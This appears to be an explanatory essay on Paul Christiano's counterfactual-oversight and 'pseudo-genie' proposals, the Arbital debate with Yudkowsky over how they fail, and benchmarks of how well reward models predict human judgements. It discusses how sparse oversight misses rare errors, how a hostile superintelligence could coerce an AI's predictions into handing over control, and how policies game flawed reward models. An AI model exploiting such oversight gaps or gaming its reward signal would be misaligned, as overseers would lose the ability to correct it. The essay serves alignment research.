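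Christiano wants the system to ask for human judgements even though the answers usually come too late to affect the decisions they concern. Real consultations give the predictor a concrete event to predict. Without them, it would have to predict something like what Bob would say if someone had trained him to oversee the system. If nobody ever trains Bob, no observation can show that the prediction was wrong.

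The overseer's answers are also training data. A sophisticated system might need very few of them, because it can learn from other things people say. Someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system may have to consult its overseer regularly to make good predictions, though many similar systems can share the answers.

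Finally, consultations give the overseer practice. A person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. Each person therefore needs to be consulted fairly often, but each machine can still consult rarely if one person oversees many machines. A warehouse machine that makes 100 decisions a day would trigger a consultation about once in 1,000 days. With 5,000 machines, one overseer would review about five decisions a day.

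Random consultations reveal common mistakes far sooner than rare ones. Suppose the system that makes a million decisions a day mispredicts its overseer in 1% of them. A consultation will reveal such a mistake about every ten days. If one kind of mistake affects only one decision in 10,000, it will come up about once in 1,000 days, and by then the system will have made it some 100,000 times. Consulting the overseer more often would reveal the mistake sooner, but the overseer would have to judge proportionally more decisions.

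In an interview with Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano also suggested that researchers could ask about the decisions where feedback would most reduce their uncertainty. The example was a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. The phone has never done anything similar and cannot tell whether the alert was welcome, so it refers the case to an evaluator. This makes better use of the evaluator's time, but it can miss mistakes that the system makes confidently. The cases it refers are also unrepresentative, so they don't directly show how often the system is wrong overall. A developer could also ask about some decisions chosen at random to estimate the overall error rate.

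### Act-based agents

The pseudo-genie belongs to a wider family of designs. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano groups together three kinds of learning system and calls them act-based agents:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action that its user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action that its user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action that its user would prefer it to take.

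When choosing the phone contract, an approval-directed agent would compare plans by the rating it expected the owner to give each choice, which makes it the most like a policy trained against a reward model. An imitation learner, which the pseudo-genie most resembles, would predict the owner's instruction and carry it out. A narrow value learner would work out what the owner wants from a phone this year, such as a low bill and a good signal, and choose accordingly.

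All three rely on what Christiano calls short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what people want done now as a step towards something else. A chess player, for instance, has preferences about making the next move, keeping a bishop, winning the game and living a fulfilling life. An act-based agent acts on preferences near the start of that list and leaves the later ones to the person.

As a result, the AI has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano considers this a drawback but also part of what makes the approach robust, since the AI is not pursuing a distant goal it may have misunderstood. The approach demands a lot of users, who have to be roughly the intellectual equals of their AI systems. Christiano expects them to manage this with help from other AI systems.

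Act-based agents also treat spoken orders differently than genies do. Christiano explained this in another Arbital discussion with the example of an order to paint all the cars pink. An act-based AI would take the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would consider both whether a step helps get the cars painted and whether it has large side effects. A spoken order differs from an unspoken one only in how much evidence the AI has about what the user wants.

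Christiano's first argument for this approach is that human attention is scarce, and becomes scarcer when AI systems help people make decisions. Suppose a person consults ten AI systems to make one decision well, and each system needs a human decision before it can answer. If each of those decisions also requires ten consultations, and so on for three levels, this brings the total to 1,111 human decisions. Each further level multiplies the work by about ten. If the AI systems predict most of these decisions, people need to make only a few.

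How much human attention an AI saves by predicting instructions depends on how often a genie would need to ask for them. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a daily check-in would probably be a small burden if the AI did a huge amount of work in between, but that progress could become very slow if a person had to understand every choice the AI made about its internal resources. Yudkowsky had in mind an AGI that carries out a few momentous tasks, such as curing cancer, so people could spend a long time on each order. Christiano was thinking of AI systems that take part in decisions of every kind, so the argument from scarce attention is much stronger in his case.

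The second argument is that a genie needs to predict people anyway. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well without "similarly good predictions about the user". Following an instruction to do no harm, for example, seems to require predicting what the user would call harm. If the genie can already make such predictions, asking the user for each instruction adds work but little safety.

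Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a cautious genie might be able to make a burrito when asked without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. It could follow the simpler rule of avoiding unnecessary effects of any kind and reporting any large effects it expects, so that a person can check them. Yudkowsky conceded that this rule is also hard to specify, since a naive version might have the AI reorganise the whole universe to minimise its own impact. But the rule does not require the AI to know which effects people would mind. The "behaviorist genies" described in the task-directed AGI article could not be converted at all. Their designers deliberately prevent them from modelling human minds in any detail, so they could not predict their own instructions.

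Christiano's argument is convincing for orders whose meaning depends on the user's tastes, but it does not show that the two kinds of prediction are equally hard. An order rules out most of what a person might have wanted. To act sensibly on "find me a cheaper phone plan", an AI has to know that people who ask for this usually want to keep a working phone. To decide without being asked, it also has to know whether this person wants anything changed this month, since they may be about to move abroad. An AI could be good enough at interpreting orders to make a useful genie without being good enough at predicting them to make a safe pseudo-genie.

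### How much the 2017 training method shares with the loop

Christiano worked on these ideas in the years before RLHF. Kumar describes a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project "Counterfactual Human Oversight", which proposed to shape a system's behaviour according to what a human operator would have done if involved. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-authored, lists five practical research problems, including how to train a system when its objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. A year later, he led the study in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

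In that study, as in the counterfactual loop, people judge a small sample of the system's behaviour, and a learned predictor supplies judgements for the rest. The table compares the two with InstructGPT.

| | Counterfactual loop | 2017 study | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | What the system should do | Which of two clips is better | Which of several answers is better |
| How much they judge | 0.001% of decisions | Under 1% of interactions | No answers during the final training loop |
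| How researchers choose the cases | At random | Mostly where predictors disagree | From answers collected beforehand |
| What happens to the prediction | The system acts on it | The system learns to raise it | The system learns to raise it |

The biggest difference, shown in the last row, is that the learning system in the 2017 study searched for behaviour the predictor would score highly, whereas a pseudo-genie carries out whatever instruction it predicts.

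The studies also differ in how the researchers chose their questions. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors at once and mostly asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This is close to the method Christiano had described to Kumar. On some tasks, however, the system did worse with this method than with pairs chosen at random.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training, and their 2017 study also provides some evidence for this. In one variation, they trained the predictor only on comparisons from the start of training, when the system was still playing badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons were no longer a good guide because the system had begun to play in ways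 that nobody had judged.

The counterfactual loop would send a small random sample of the system's current decisions to a person for feedback for as long as the system ran. InstructGPT's final training loop had no such feedback.

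## Whether a pseudo-genie fails only when its predictions are wrong

In the Arbital debate, Christiano made two claims about how a pseudo-genie could go wrong. In both, he assumed that the original genie is safe as long as people answer its questions.

- **Weak claim:** the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would fail catastrophically too.
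- **Strong claim:** if the user behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the original genie would fail catastrophically too.

The difference matters because even an ideal prediction method makes mistakes, as Christiano notes in *Active learning for opaque predictors*, since what people have said so far does not determine what they will say next. Any of those mistakes could be fatal if only the weak claim is true. If the strong claim is true, developers only have to prevent the glaring ones, and Christiano thought a very weak model of human behaviour would prevent most of those.

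Yudkowsky (2015) answered both claims in one comment. Christiano's closing comment did not address the objections one by one, but he answered several of them elsewhere.

### Why the weak claim looks obvious

Christiano called the weak claim obvious on its face, and a simple argument supports it. If the genie and the pseudo-genie start in the same situation, they behave identically until the genie first consults its user. If the pseudo-genie predicts the answer correctly, it does what the genie does next, so both reach the second consultation in the same situation. The same reasoning applies to every later consultation. So if all the predictions are right, the pseudo-genie can end in catastrophe only if the genie does.

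Replacing a conversation with a prediction can also leave people less time to react, which this argument doesn't account for. A genie that waits a day for each answer gives its user a day to see what the last order did and everyone else a day to complain. A pseudo-genie might carry out thousands of orders in that time. To match the genie, it would have to predict the complaints and the user's response to them.

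The exception for the original genie's own failures also covers more failures than it seems to. Suppose the genie fails catastrophically on one order in a million. A user who gives it one order a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for a catastrophe. A pseudo-genie that predicts and carries out a million orders a day would cause about one a day. The weak claim is still true, because the genie would have failed on the same orders, but no user would have had time to give that many.

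### A user who did not live through the earlier rounds

Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim only "so long as nothing goes wrong", and gave an example of what could go wrong. A genie's user has dealt with 99 orders before the hundredth, while a pseudo-genie's user may never have heard of them and may therefore respond differently.

Suppose a trading system buys 0.3% of a company's shares in each of 99 trades. A user who had approved every trade would probably notice that they now owned almost 30% of the company, and might stop there. But if the system had not consulted the user until trade 100, they would see one small, sensible purchase and approve it.

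The system could therefore predict what the user would say if consulted now, with no memory of the earlier trades, or what the user would say after living through all 99. Real consultations can test the first prediction, but the answer may differ from the one the genie would have received. The weak claim depends on the second prediction, which nobody can check because nobody has lived through the trades.

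Christiano's design partly solves this problem, because the counterfactual loop in his Arbital essay gives the person relevant context. A summary showing that the fund owns 30% of the company would mostly replace the person's own memory. In the debate, Christiano also acknowledged that people would have to give instructions slightly differently to such a system. But someone must decide which facts are relevant, and a user cannot read the history of a system that makes a million decisions a day. If the summary leaves out the total holding, the system can predict the user's answer perfectly and still make the purchase that the genie's user would have stopped.

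People may also behave oddly because a consultation is so rare. *Humans get different counterfactuals* considers an AI whose "on" signal has a tiny chance of failing. If it did fail, people might decide that their whole picture of the world was wrong, or simply switch the AI on again. The post proposes adding an ordinary fault that blocks the signal 1% of the time and that people can't tell apart from the rare one. If the rare fault has a 0.001% chance of occurring, the ordinary one causes 99.9% of blocked signals, so people have reason to treat any blocked signal as routine.

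An overseer whom the system consults ten times a day is unlikely to find another consultation startling, but someone who expects to hear from it once in several years is more likely to. Frequent practice consultations that the overseer cannot distinguish from real ones would help in a similar way.

### Predictions detailed enough to be people

Yudkowsky's next caveat was that the weak claim holds only if "mindcrime" does not count as a catastrophe. According to Arbital, this is Bostrom's term for moral harm that occurs inside an AI's computations, for instance if the AI simulates conscious beings and makes them suffer. An AI could do this by accident while trying to predict people. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that the most precise model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person itself. If someone asked such a model whether it was conscious, it would reply as the original person would.

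If a system predicted a million judgements a day by simulating 45 minutes of human deliberation for each, it would simulate about 86 years of human thought every day. If those simulations were conscious and suffered, the system would be a counterexample to the weak claim, because this harm could occur even if every prediction were accurate and the original genie were safe. Better predictions might make the harm worse if they required more detailed simulations.

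An AI might not need to simulate anyone, though. As Arbital's article points out, an efficient model could work with probabilities over many possible states of mind without representing one exact person. But according to the article, this is not a full answer. A model that leaves out much of a mind can still contain enough of it to be conscious, and it can have moral standing without being the same person as the original.

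One proposed safeguard is a test that identifies some programs as definitely not people, so that an AI could run only those. Nobody knows how to write a useful test, since it would have to rule out personhood for some programs complex enough to predict people well. Asking an AI what people would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought would be unsafe too, because the AI might have to simulate people to find out.

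The weak claim therefore needs two amendments. The predictions must match what the genie's user would have said after experiencing the earlier rounds, and the prediction process must not itself cause a catastrophe. The argument for the amended claim holds if events outside the system also run the same course. Yudkowsky thought that he and Christiano probably mostly agreed on the weak claim and differed mainly over how good the predictions would be.

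### Whether good predictions would be available at critical moments

Yudkowsky did not expect most of the genies people would want to build to predict their users reliably at "the most critical junctures". He therefore thought most attempts to convert a genie into a pseudo-genie would fail because of inaccurate predictions. If a genie could reliably predict every order it received, he thought the conversion would take much less work than building the genie had, but he suggested that predicting every order might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level.

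Consulting people on randomly chosen decisions does little to test a system's predictions about rare, momentous ones. Suppose a system faces one momentous decision a year and consults a person on one decision in 100,000. On average, a person will consider a momentous decision once every 100,000 years. An excellent record on routine decisions would provide little evidence of how well the system predicts people's judgements when the stakes are high and the situation is new.

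In another Arbital discussion, Christiano replied to a similar worry by saying he wanted to turn as much of the problem as possible into a learning problem, then find out by experiment which parts were hard. Yudkowsky worried that people might not be able to settle the question before the system could do serious damage. A simple system might learn a concept perfectly because its test problems closely resembled its training problems. That would not show whether a much more capable system could apply the concept to unfamiliar situations.

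Christiano replies differently in his essay on the counterfactual loop, arguing that the predictor never needs abilities beyond a human's. He concludes that good enough predictors will exist by the time AI reaches broadly human level. But people also mispredict each other in unfamiliar situations, and a system that predicts routine choices as well as a human does may not predict momentous ones as well. How well current systems predict people has to be measured.

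Developers could also leave the most momentous decisions to real people. A system that makes a million decisions a day could wait for a person to answer one a year without much overall delay. It would have to identify that decision, but recognising that an action will have large effects may be easier than predicting what someone will think of them. This system would be a mixture of a genie and a pseudo-genie, and the weak claim would need to hold only for ordinary decisions.

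### The ten barrels

Yudkowsky's main caveat about the strong claim concerned the phrase "obviously and badly wrong". He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which contains white balls. The person is appalled because red is nothing like white.

The AI's prediction was reasonable given the evidence it had, though the person sees it as an obvious blunder. After nine red barrels in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a 10/11 chance, or 91%, that the next will be red.

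The strong claim is false if "obviously wrong" means unreasonable given the evidence, because a reasonable prediction about the tenth barrel could cause a catastrophe. If the phrase means obvious to the user, the barrel example does not refute the claim but makes it less reassuring, because developers cannot rule out such errors by building a system that reasons well from its data.

The first nine barrels stand for value judgements that an AI has seen people make, and the tenth stands for a judgement that does not follow from them. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes properties that an AI would not correct in itself by becoming more intelligent. An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct the mistake as it improves, but one that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing has no reason to change, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill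 that made him want to kill people. Similarly, where a concept depends on human values, knowing more about the physical world may not reveal its boundaries.

Christiano replied that designers could build an AI that defers to real or hypothetical human judgements about such matters. Deferring to a real judgement solves the barrel problem because the person looks inside, but to defer to a hypothetical one, the AI must predict what the person would see, which it already could not do.

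The AI could ask whenever it was unsure. If it required 95% confidence before acting on a prediction, it would have asked about the tenth barrel. But after 99 red barrels, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of another red, so the AI would go ahead without asking. A confidence threshold helps with surprises only if the predictor gives them a reasonably high probability.

### Warnings that are rare in each round

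Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky first considered a genie whose user checks a plan from ten angles. If each check has an independent 30% chance of revealing a fatal flaw, the user will find the flaw 97% of the time. But the user will probably miss it on any single check, so a system that always acts on the most likely response will predict ten misses and go ahead. Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely, since a person who misses a flaw from one angle will often miss it from the others. When that happens, the original genie would probably fail as well.

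He found the general pattern more worrying. Suppose that in each round of orders there is a 1% chance the user will give a warning that averts a disaster. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, over 100 rounds and 99.996% over 1,000. A system that always acts on the most likely response never acts on a warning, however long it runs, because silence is 99 times as likely as a warning in every round.

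This is a counterexample to the strong claim, because none of the 1,000 predictions would be obviously wrong. About ten would still be wrong, which is all the weak claim requires.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the warning becomes more likely as the silence continues. Suppose the user is certain to give it once in 100 rounds, at a random moment. The chance that it comes in the next round is 2% after 50 silent rounds, 10% after 90 and 100% after 99, so failing to predict it in the final round would be an obvious error. But the number of rounds may have no limit. The warning may then never become the most likely response, and conditions may slowly deteriorate over a million rounds. The reply also depends on the system predicting a user who remembers the silent rounds. A user consulted for the first time has no such memory, and may be no more likely to give the warning in round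 100 than in round 1.

A better fix is for the system to choose a response at random, giving each one its predicted probability. If it predicts a 1% chance of the warning in each round, it will receive at least one warning in 63% of 100-round runs, as often as the genie would.

Sampling works only if the probabilities are right. If the predictor puts the chance of a warning at 0.1% when it is really 1%, sampling will produce one in only 9.5% of 100-round runs. Real consultations could eventually expose the error, but a system that rarely consults anyone would miss many warnings first.

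Sampling can also produce approvals that no real person would give. Suppose a user has a settled objection to a plan and would refuse it every time, but the predictor assigns refusal a probability of only 99%. If the system proposes the plan 100 times and draws a fresh response each time, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one approval. To avoid this, the system has to store its earlier draws and keep later ones consistent with them.

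Earlier in the debate, Christiano had suggested using a classifier to flag any instruction that the user had at least a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously. He thought this would catch most of the instructions people really would object to, as long as nothing in the system was searching for plans that evade the classifier. The table compares the three rules, assuming that the predicted probabilities are correct for the warnings and that the user in the last column really has a settled objection.

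| Rule | Acts on a warning with a 1% chance per round, over 100 rounds | Acts on a warning with a 0.1% chance per round, over 1,000 rounds | Approves a plan with a 1% predicted chance of approval, after 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest response | Never | Never | Never |
| Draw a fresh response each round | 63% of the time | 63% of the time | 63% of the time |
| Stop if an objection has at least a 1% chance | Always, in the first round | Never | Never |

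The threshold catches the 1% warning at once but misses the 0.1% warning for the same reason the first rule does. Lowering it would catch rarer warnings but cause more false alarms. At a 1% chance of objection, 99 of every 100 stops are unnecessary. A system could instead add up the small chances over many rounds and consult a real person when the total became too large. With a 0.1% chance per round, the total reaches 10% after 100 rounds. This would fix the accumulation problem for any warning that the predictor gives some chance of occurring, including those too rare to trigger the threshold.

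### Whether a wrong prediction is an ordinary mistake

Christiano had a separate argument for why prediction errors would rarely be catastrophic. He and Yudkowsky worried about failures in which a capable AI pursues goals alien to people. A system that misjudges what its user would say has made a mistake about one instruction. It may briefly do something the user does not want, but Christiano saw this as similar to any other mistake about how to do a task. In his essay on the counterfactual loop, he similarly wrote that a system with a weak predictor may make errors an overseer would have caught, but that these errors do not come from a difference between its preferences and the overseer's.

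Christiano's example was an instruction that would predictably kill the user. Nobody would give such an instruction outside exceptional circumstances, and predicting this does not require a full account of human values. He asked whether losing control of one's machines was so much subtler than dying that a predictor would miss it.

Yudkowsky expected a pseudo-genie to predict instructions that would lead to its user's death. He agreed that early systems would make errors quite unlike those a perceptive person makes about someone else. He doubted that every fatal outcome from later systems would involve a prediction error, since a system might find a deadly plan that the user really would approve by mistake.

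Christiano's argument is strongest against the idea that any misunderstanding of human values must produce an AI with hostile aims. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he maintained that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures and does not appear by magic. For example, a pseudo-genie that buys the wrong shares because it misjudged its user has not acquired a lasting desire to own them.

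But a predictor might itself contain the kind of optimisation that Christiano wanted to avoid. One way to predict a person's plan is to work out their goal and then plan towards it. A system that was very good at planning but only fair at recognising goals could predict an effective plan for the wrong goal. While the error lasted, an AI that followed this prediction would act as if it were competently pursuing a goal the person did not have.

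Mispredictions need not give a system alien goals, but they can still be catastrophic. Christiano thought a pseudo-genie was much more likely to kill its user directly than to create an alien superintelligence. Calling errors temporary also assumes that someone will notice them while they can still be corrected. That is plausible for a bad share purchase, but not for an irreversible action or a slow decline in which each step looks acceptable.

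### An AI that believes it is in a simulation

When Christiano stated the strong claim, he set aside the case where a pseudo-genie believes it is inside a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence is about to replace its user. The pseudo-genie would then predict responses that the real user would never give.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a way to manipulate an AI's predictions. Suppose a distant superintelligence simulates 99,999 copies of an AI, none of which can tell that it is a copy. In every simulation, the user's next instruction is to hand over control. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of the 100,000, it is 99.999% sure that it will receive this instruction. A pseudo-genie acts on its prediction, so the real AI would hand over control. A genie that waited for its user's actual instruction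 would avoid this, because the distant superintelligence cannot control what the real user types.

The case is consistent with the strong claim, since the prediction is obviously and badly wrong. But it undermines the hope that better predictors will make such errors disappear, because only an AI sophisticated enough to reason about distant superintelligences could fall for the trick.

Christiano (2015) distinguished between mild and severe forms of the problem. In the mild form, the AI makes a few errors, people correct them, and the total damage is limited. In the severe form, the AI is so sure it is in a simulation that it could make tens of thousands of errors. He regarded this as a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation ought to generalise from those errors.

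An AI that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule would learn even faster. Suppose it starts out 0.001% confident that it is in the real world, where the user always responds normally. Each time it assigns at least a 50% chance to an abnormal response and then sees a normal one, that confidence at least doubles. This can happen at most 16 times, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Even if the AI started at one in 10²⁸, it could make this error at most 93 times.

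However, the AI learns from an error only when it sees a real response. If it consults its user on one decision in 100,000, it takes an average of 1.6 million decisions to receive 16 corrections. A simulation might also match reality until a moment the attacker chooses, so that earlier consultations provide no evidence against it. Christiano's *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a predictor that assigns equal probability to the real world and a hostile simulation, which differ in only a few strategically chosen situations. One real answer in such a situation would rule out the simulation, so the problem is to find the situation before the system acts in it.

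*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes a system that runs several predictors, at least one of which is good, and consults a person whenever those with good records disagree significantly about a question. The system acts on the person's answer and lowers the scores of the predictors that were wrong. A hostile predictor cannot invent a harmful question to put to the person, because it can only disagree about questions that arise anyway, but it can wait until there is no time to ask. To address this, the paper proposes looking ahead for questions on which the predictors will disagree, using a search too limited for a hostile predictor to steer.

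Yudkowsky doubted that correcting errors would be enough, because the AI's belief that it is in a simulation might be true. If a superintelligence runs a million copies, most of the AIs in that position are in simulations, so a process that removes only false beliefs would not remove it. Christiano replied that an AI should not treat itself as equally likely to be any of the copies, and that calling such beliefs true or false already relies on too many philosophical assumptions.

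Others have continued the argument in discussions of Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reports that its author came to somewhat doubt the view that if an ideal reasoner takes the simulation seriously, people should too, and so there is no attack. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the worry does not depend on Solomonoff induction.

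The Arbital article recommends keeping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences unless it is a full sovereign. Christiano thought this futile for a sophisticated AI, because people can imagine such scenarios themselves. He expected the safeguards that AI systems need against ordinary prediction errors to cover this case too. Those safeguards would have to prevent a few errors from doing serious damage, even if every predictor made the same error at once and kept making it until a person stepped in. Christiano called this requirement "a very hard constraint".

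## How well AI systems predict human judgements

Reward models and pseudo-genies both depend on predicting what people would say. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes fail, because people disagree with one another and are not always consistent in their own judgements.

### How often people agree

Suppose 80% of labellers would prefer answer A to answer B. Two labellers chosen at random will agree about this pair 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A predictor that always predicts A will match a random labeller 80% of the time. A predictor can therefore match people more often than they match each other, by predicting the majority's choice.

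The highest accuracy a predictor of labellers' choices can reach depends on how their disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair divided them in the same proportion, about 84 to 16, the best possible predictor would score 84%. If they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, no predictor could beat 72.6%. OpenAI's reward models scored 72.4%, so they could have improved by anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

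These ceilings apply to a predictor that doesn't know whose judgement it is predicting. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy and different from one annotator to the next. Only the noise is unpredictable in principle. If half the labellers always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, two random labellers agree half the time, but a system that knew each labeller's preference could predict every choice. A pseudo-genie predicts a particular person, so its ceiling depends on how consistently that person would answer the same question.

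Agreement is also much lower on some tasks than on others. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had a student check samples from seven of the datasets of good and bad answers in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. The student agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time when guessing which of two comments in an online debate had received more votes.

Experts can agree with each other little more often than they would by chance. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. There were three proposals for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal. Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

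The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Overall agreement was 49%, no higher than before. But where a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. These confident judgements made up less than a fifth of the total. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

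### Reward-model benchmarks

To test a reward model, researchers usually give it answers whose correct order they already know, and count how often it scores the right one highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them real users' requests to chatbots. In five of its six subject areas, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the model must score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring "red" much higher than "green".

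The best reward model on RewardBench 2, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, scored 84.1% overall. It picked the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time, but it picked the answer that obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, only 66.3% of the time. No other leading model did better on that task. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

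These percentages mostly measure how well a reward model recognises correct answers, rather than how well it predicts what people would choose. A program checked which answers followed the precise instructions, and two language models had to agree that an answer to a factual question was accurate. Malik and colleagues preferred such labels because human preferences are subjective. A reward model that accurately predicted labellers would lose points wherever they accepted a confidently stated mistake, so a high score could occur with a small judgement gap and a large prediction gap, or the reverse.

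Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether an answer's style can sway a reward model. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model to resist the influence of style. It lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, and judges both answers by them. Training rewarded the model only if its verdict was correct, and rewarded it more when its reasons matched reference evidence prepared by another AI model.

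The version with 8 billion parameters scored 86.1% on the original RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%. It scored only 63.2% on RM-Bench's programming questions. An older reward model, ArmoRM, scored higher on RewardBench (90.4%) but lower on RM-Bench (67.7%), so which reward model looks more accurate can depend on the benchmark. The commercial models in the comparison date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

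### Judging answers unlike the training examples

Predictions of human judgement are most useful where people cannot easily check the answers, but the predictions are also hard to check there. Clymer and colleagues studied this problem by analogy, training reward models to judge one kind of answer and testing them on another, using only answers that people could check. They built 69 of these shifts between training and testing.

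In one of the stronger results, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, was trained to judge answers to Python programming instructions. It then picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. This could mean that it had learned to recognise whether an answer follows an instruction.

More carefully designed tests suggested otherwise. In one, the task is to name, without capital letters, an animal that barks, but the prompt includes an offer of $100 for an answer in capitals. Reward models trained on ordinary examples often failed when an incorrect answer came with such an offer. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models were scoring responses by whether they resembled what a person on the internet might write. The models also tended to give higher scores to whichever response was more predictable as text. The more predictable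 response is usually the better one, which helps to explain both the good results and the failures.

The researchers collected the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark and tried several ways to improve the reward models. The methods that used the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training, but still performed close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts.

The models in this study are now old and small, and later benchmarks cover only parts of what it tested. In 2025, the leading reward models on RewardBench 2 still scored lowest on precise instructions, and RightDiff's scores on RM-Bench show that misleading style is still a problem in 2026. Neither benchmark repeats the test with bribes. These results are evidence that reward models still struggle to recognise whether an answer follows an instruction, but not that current models make the same human-like mistakes.

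### Predicting what experts would choose

Baig and colleagues turned their researchers' scores into a test for AI models by keeping only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well other researchers would do on the test, the team drew a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher drawn score was also the one the first researcher had scored higher 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

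The highest-scoring AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as 41%, and almost none of their scores were clearly different from chance, since a score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of working as agents. Baig and colleagues still think that future models could do as well as human researchers.

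Fable 5 did worse when both proposals addressed the same research question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred proposal by up to 25 points.

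A predictor that is right a quarter of the time on some kind of case does worse there than guessing. A policy trained against it would learn to write proposals that answer the question directly at the expense of whatever experts care about more. However, eighteen pairs are too few to measure this effect precisely.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and the model had too little to work with. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. If that estimate is right, the labels record quick impressions. Christiano's counterfactual loop would have a system predict what an overseer would conclude after perhaps hours of thought, which might be easier or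 harder to predict.

### Predicting a particular person

Most reward models predict the judgement of labellers in general, but a pseudo-genie has to predict its own user's judgement. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognise what suits an individual. They started from 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the second kind about 1.5.

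Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, achieved the highest accuracy in any subject, at 75.9%. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%. The models saw the question and the two answers but nothing about the user, so they were not really predicting individuals' preferences. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance scores to an overlap between what individuals want and what people generally like. The answers also differed somewhat in general quality. On the questions about society, raters scored the better-fitting answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the others 4.30, so a model could have gained some accuracy without any insight into the user.

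Adding a user's history to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate, because they had not been trained to use it. Five methods designed to learn personal preferences scored between 49% and 68%. Some of these were at a disadvantage because they learn from several questions by the same user, and this dataset has only one question per user.

Baig and colleagues found a related problem when they showed models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements. The models often picked up simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples helped only some of the models.

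Neither experiment measures the kind of prediction a pseudo-genie has to make. Ma and colleagues took their labels from lists of criteria rather than from users' own choices. A direct test would compare a system's predictions with the instructions a person later gives. Asking the person some of the same questions twice would show how much of the error comes from the person's own inconsistency.

### Why high accuracy does not make optimisation safe

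Suppose 1% of a policy's answers cite an invented source, and those answers are worse than all the rest. One reward model ranks the other answers perfectly but puts every answer with an invented source at the top. It is wrong only when it compares an answer that cites an invented source with one that doesn't, which happens in 2% of random pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. A second reward model also gets 2% of pairs wrong, but all of its errors are between answers of almost equal quality.

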